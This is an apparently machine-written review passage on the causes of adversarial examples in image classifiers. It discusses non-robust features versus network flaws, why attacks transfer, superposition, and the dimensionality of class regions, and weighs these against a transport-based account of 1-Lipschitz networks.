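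| Attack | Fools the target network | Has the same effect on a new network | Correct answers after training on next-class labels | Answers that match the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but they hardly ever transferred to other networks, and a network trained on them learned only the visible pictures. This result is also evidence against simple copying, because the labels again matched the first network's answers but the new network didn't recover what the first one had learned.

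The experiment shows that these perturbations contain little usable information about the chosen class, but not that they contain no class information at all. The second term of the loss removes features of the chosen class, but it can also add faint features of the correct class, which would help the new network learn the shifted labels. Nakkiran may therefore go slightly too far in describing the perturbations as bugs, meaning flaws in one network that contain no information about the data.

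His second example avoids this problem. Each image is all white or all black, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. If pixels range from −1 (black) to +1 (white), a classifier that uses average brightness withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was still robust. Fitting the wrong labels apparently made the network's output change much more steeply with its input, which is the kind of flaw the local account describes.

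Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing the flaws in networks won't remove the vulnerability as long as photographs contain useful but fragile features. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The same image can have some perturbations that use these features and others that exploit flaws in the network, and which kind an attacker finds depends on the search.

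It is less clear whether the shortest perturbation exploits a flaw in the classifier or moves the image toward the other class. The relabelling experiments use PGD to reduce the loss as far as the budget allows, which can take an image well past the decision boundary. A shorter perturbation might rely more on a flaw and contain less class information. Repeating the experiments with DeepFool, which looks for the shortest perturbation, could test this, though shorter perturbations would also leave a fainter pattern to learn from.

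### Why perturbations transfer

A perturbation that fools one network often fools others, which would be unlikely if each network had its own accidental flaws. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features works on many of them. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which networks share vulnerable directions, and it gives a reason for them to share these directions.

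To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images they had made with the ResNet-50. The more accurately an architecture then classified real test images, the more often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's perturbations fall on the same trend line. Those perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and training on them doesn't help a network classify real images.

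The transport account also predicts that attacks transfer between hKR networks. If a training image has only one partner, the gradient of any exact minimiser of the hKR loss, if it exists at that image, must point along the line to that partner. An attack on one such network should therefore point in the right direction for another. It might still stop short of the other network's boundary, because the loss doesn't always determine where the boundary falls between partners. We could test this without knowing the transport plan by comparing the gradients of several independently trained hKR networks. Disagreement would count against the transport account, but agreement could also come from shared features.

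### Class information does not make an attack a transport path

The relabelling results contradict Serrurier and colleagues' description of attacks on ordinary networks as local noise, at least for many PGD attacks. But the results don't show that these attacks follow a transport path. The perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, which is no more than a twelfth of the distance between any cat image and any dog image in Pydi and Jog's sample.

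Ilyas and colleagues also study two Gaussian classes with the same noise, for which transport again shifts every point by the difference between the class averages. Like Bhagoji and colleagues, they trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the noise. They also prove that L2 adversarial training reduces the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line joining the averages. In this setting, it therefore improves the worst-case alignment with the transport direction without a transport loss. With more than two dimensions, however, the angle can still grow for some datasets.

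Repeating the next-class experiment with a transport-trained network would be a poor test of the transport account. If the transport-trained network resisted perturbations of length 0.5, the new network would probably learn the visible pictures, as it did when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. Perturbations large enough to change the decision might also change the visible evidence, so success would not show that they had used non-robust features.

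### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer with $n$ neurons has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. But most features are absent from most images, so the network can store more than $n$ of them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

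The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, activating it by an amount $a_i$ makes feature $j$ seem active by $a_i\, v_i^\top v_j$. In ordinary images few features are active at once, and the network can suppress the small errors. An attacker can instead change many features slightly and choose their signs so that the errors add up:

$$\sum_i \delta_i\, v_i^\top v_{\text{target}}.$$

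Suppose a layer stores 100 features in random directions in a 20-dimensional space. Two of these directions overlap by about 0.18 on average. Changing 99 of the features by 0.01 each can therefore shift the value read for the remaining one by about 0.18, while changing that feature itself by 0.01 shifts the value by only 0.01. The small changes add up across features as they do across pixels in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

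Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input values into 20 and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each value was non-zero, because networks store more features per dimension when features are rare. They attacked each network with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. With an attack from earlier work, the correlation was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

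Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make attacks harder, so this change in the data would hide the effect instead of creating it. A greater limitation is that these small networks have no classes, so attacks on them cause reconstruction errors rather than wrong labels.

Gorton and Lewis could change robustness but not superposition in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. With the same number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no alternative explanation. One possible alternative is that adversarial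 training confines a network's activity to fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped.

They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average count from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work through many features at once. FGSM raised it only to 128. If the FGSM images also fooled the network, an attack doesn't need such a large increase.

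Superposition predicts that perturbations look like noise, because they mix many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. They should also transfer between networks that arrange the same features in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by saying that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. This explanation seems incomplete, because a feature that happens to overlap with "deer" inside one network needn't be common in pictures of deer. A new network would learn something true about deer only if the perturbations also contained features that deer have.

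Superposition mostly supports the local account, since it explains how unrelated detail could change a decision. It is also compatible with the transport account, because a 1-Lipschitz network can contain overlapping features as long as their combined effect stays within the slope limit. Superposition could then help explain why unconstrained networks are fragile, while the loss determines the direction of attacks on constrained ones.

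### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues base their geometric explanation on the set of images to which a network gives more than 90% probability for one class. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%. They then measure how widely the samples spread. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

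$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, this gives $k$. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values:

| Images of one class | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 |

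On ImageNet, the participation ratio was about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50, out of a possible 150,528. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people would, which they call exponential misalignment. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

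They use a simple model to explain why dimension might matter. If a class region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space with $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distance to it from a random point is

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For CIFAR-10, with radii chosen to match an ordinary network, this distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. In the real networks, too, noise images had to move less to reach regions with a higher participation ratio.

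However, the sampling method itself produces part of this relationship. The starting noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples barely move and their participation ratio stays near 3,072. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how easily noise can be pushed into any class, which is close to the vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

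High dimension also doesn't guarantee vulnerability. The earlier linear classifier that separates bright images from dark ones constrains only one direction, so its class regions have a participation ratio of about 3,071, yet it can resist small attacks. The correlation across real networks is still informative, but it doesn't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability.

The samples themselves are more persuasive. Samples from ordinary networks look like noise, though this too may be due to where the search starts. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest participation ratios look like recognisable dogs, horses and deer, even though the search began from noise. This agrees with the earlier evidence that robust networks can have readable gradients.

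The geometry doesn't require perturbations to contain class information, so it doesn't explain the relabelling results. It also doesn't predict that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, because two networks could have large class regions in different places. Salvatore and colleagues call the evidence for non-robust features empirically robust, but argue that these features alone can't explain why a robust network's entire class region shrinks. Their explanation supports the local account's claim that meaningless changes can alter a decision, but replaces small, isolated flaws with very large regions that the network assigns to the wrong class.

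It is less informative about the transport account, which concerns paths between real images. The hKR loss may barely constrain the score away from the training images and their transport rays, and the sampling begins from random noise, which is far from both. A transport-trained network could therefore have noise-like images in its class regions and still follow the correct path from one photograph towards another.
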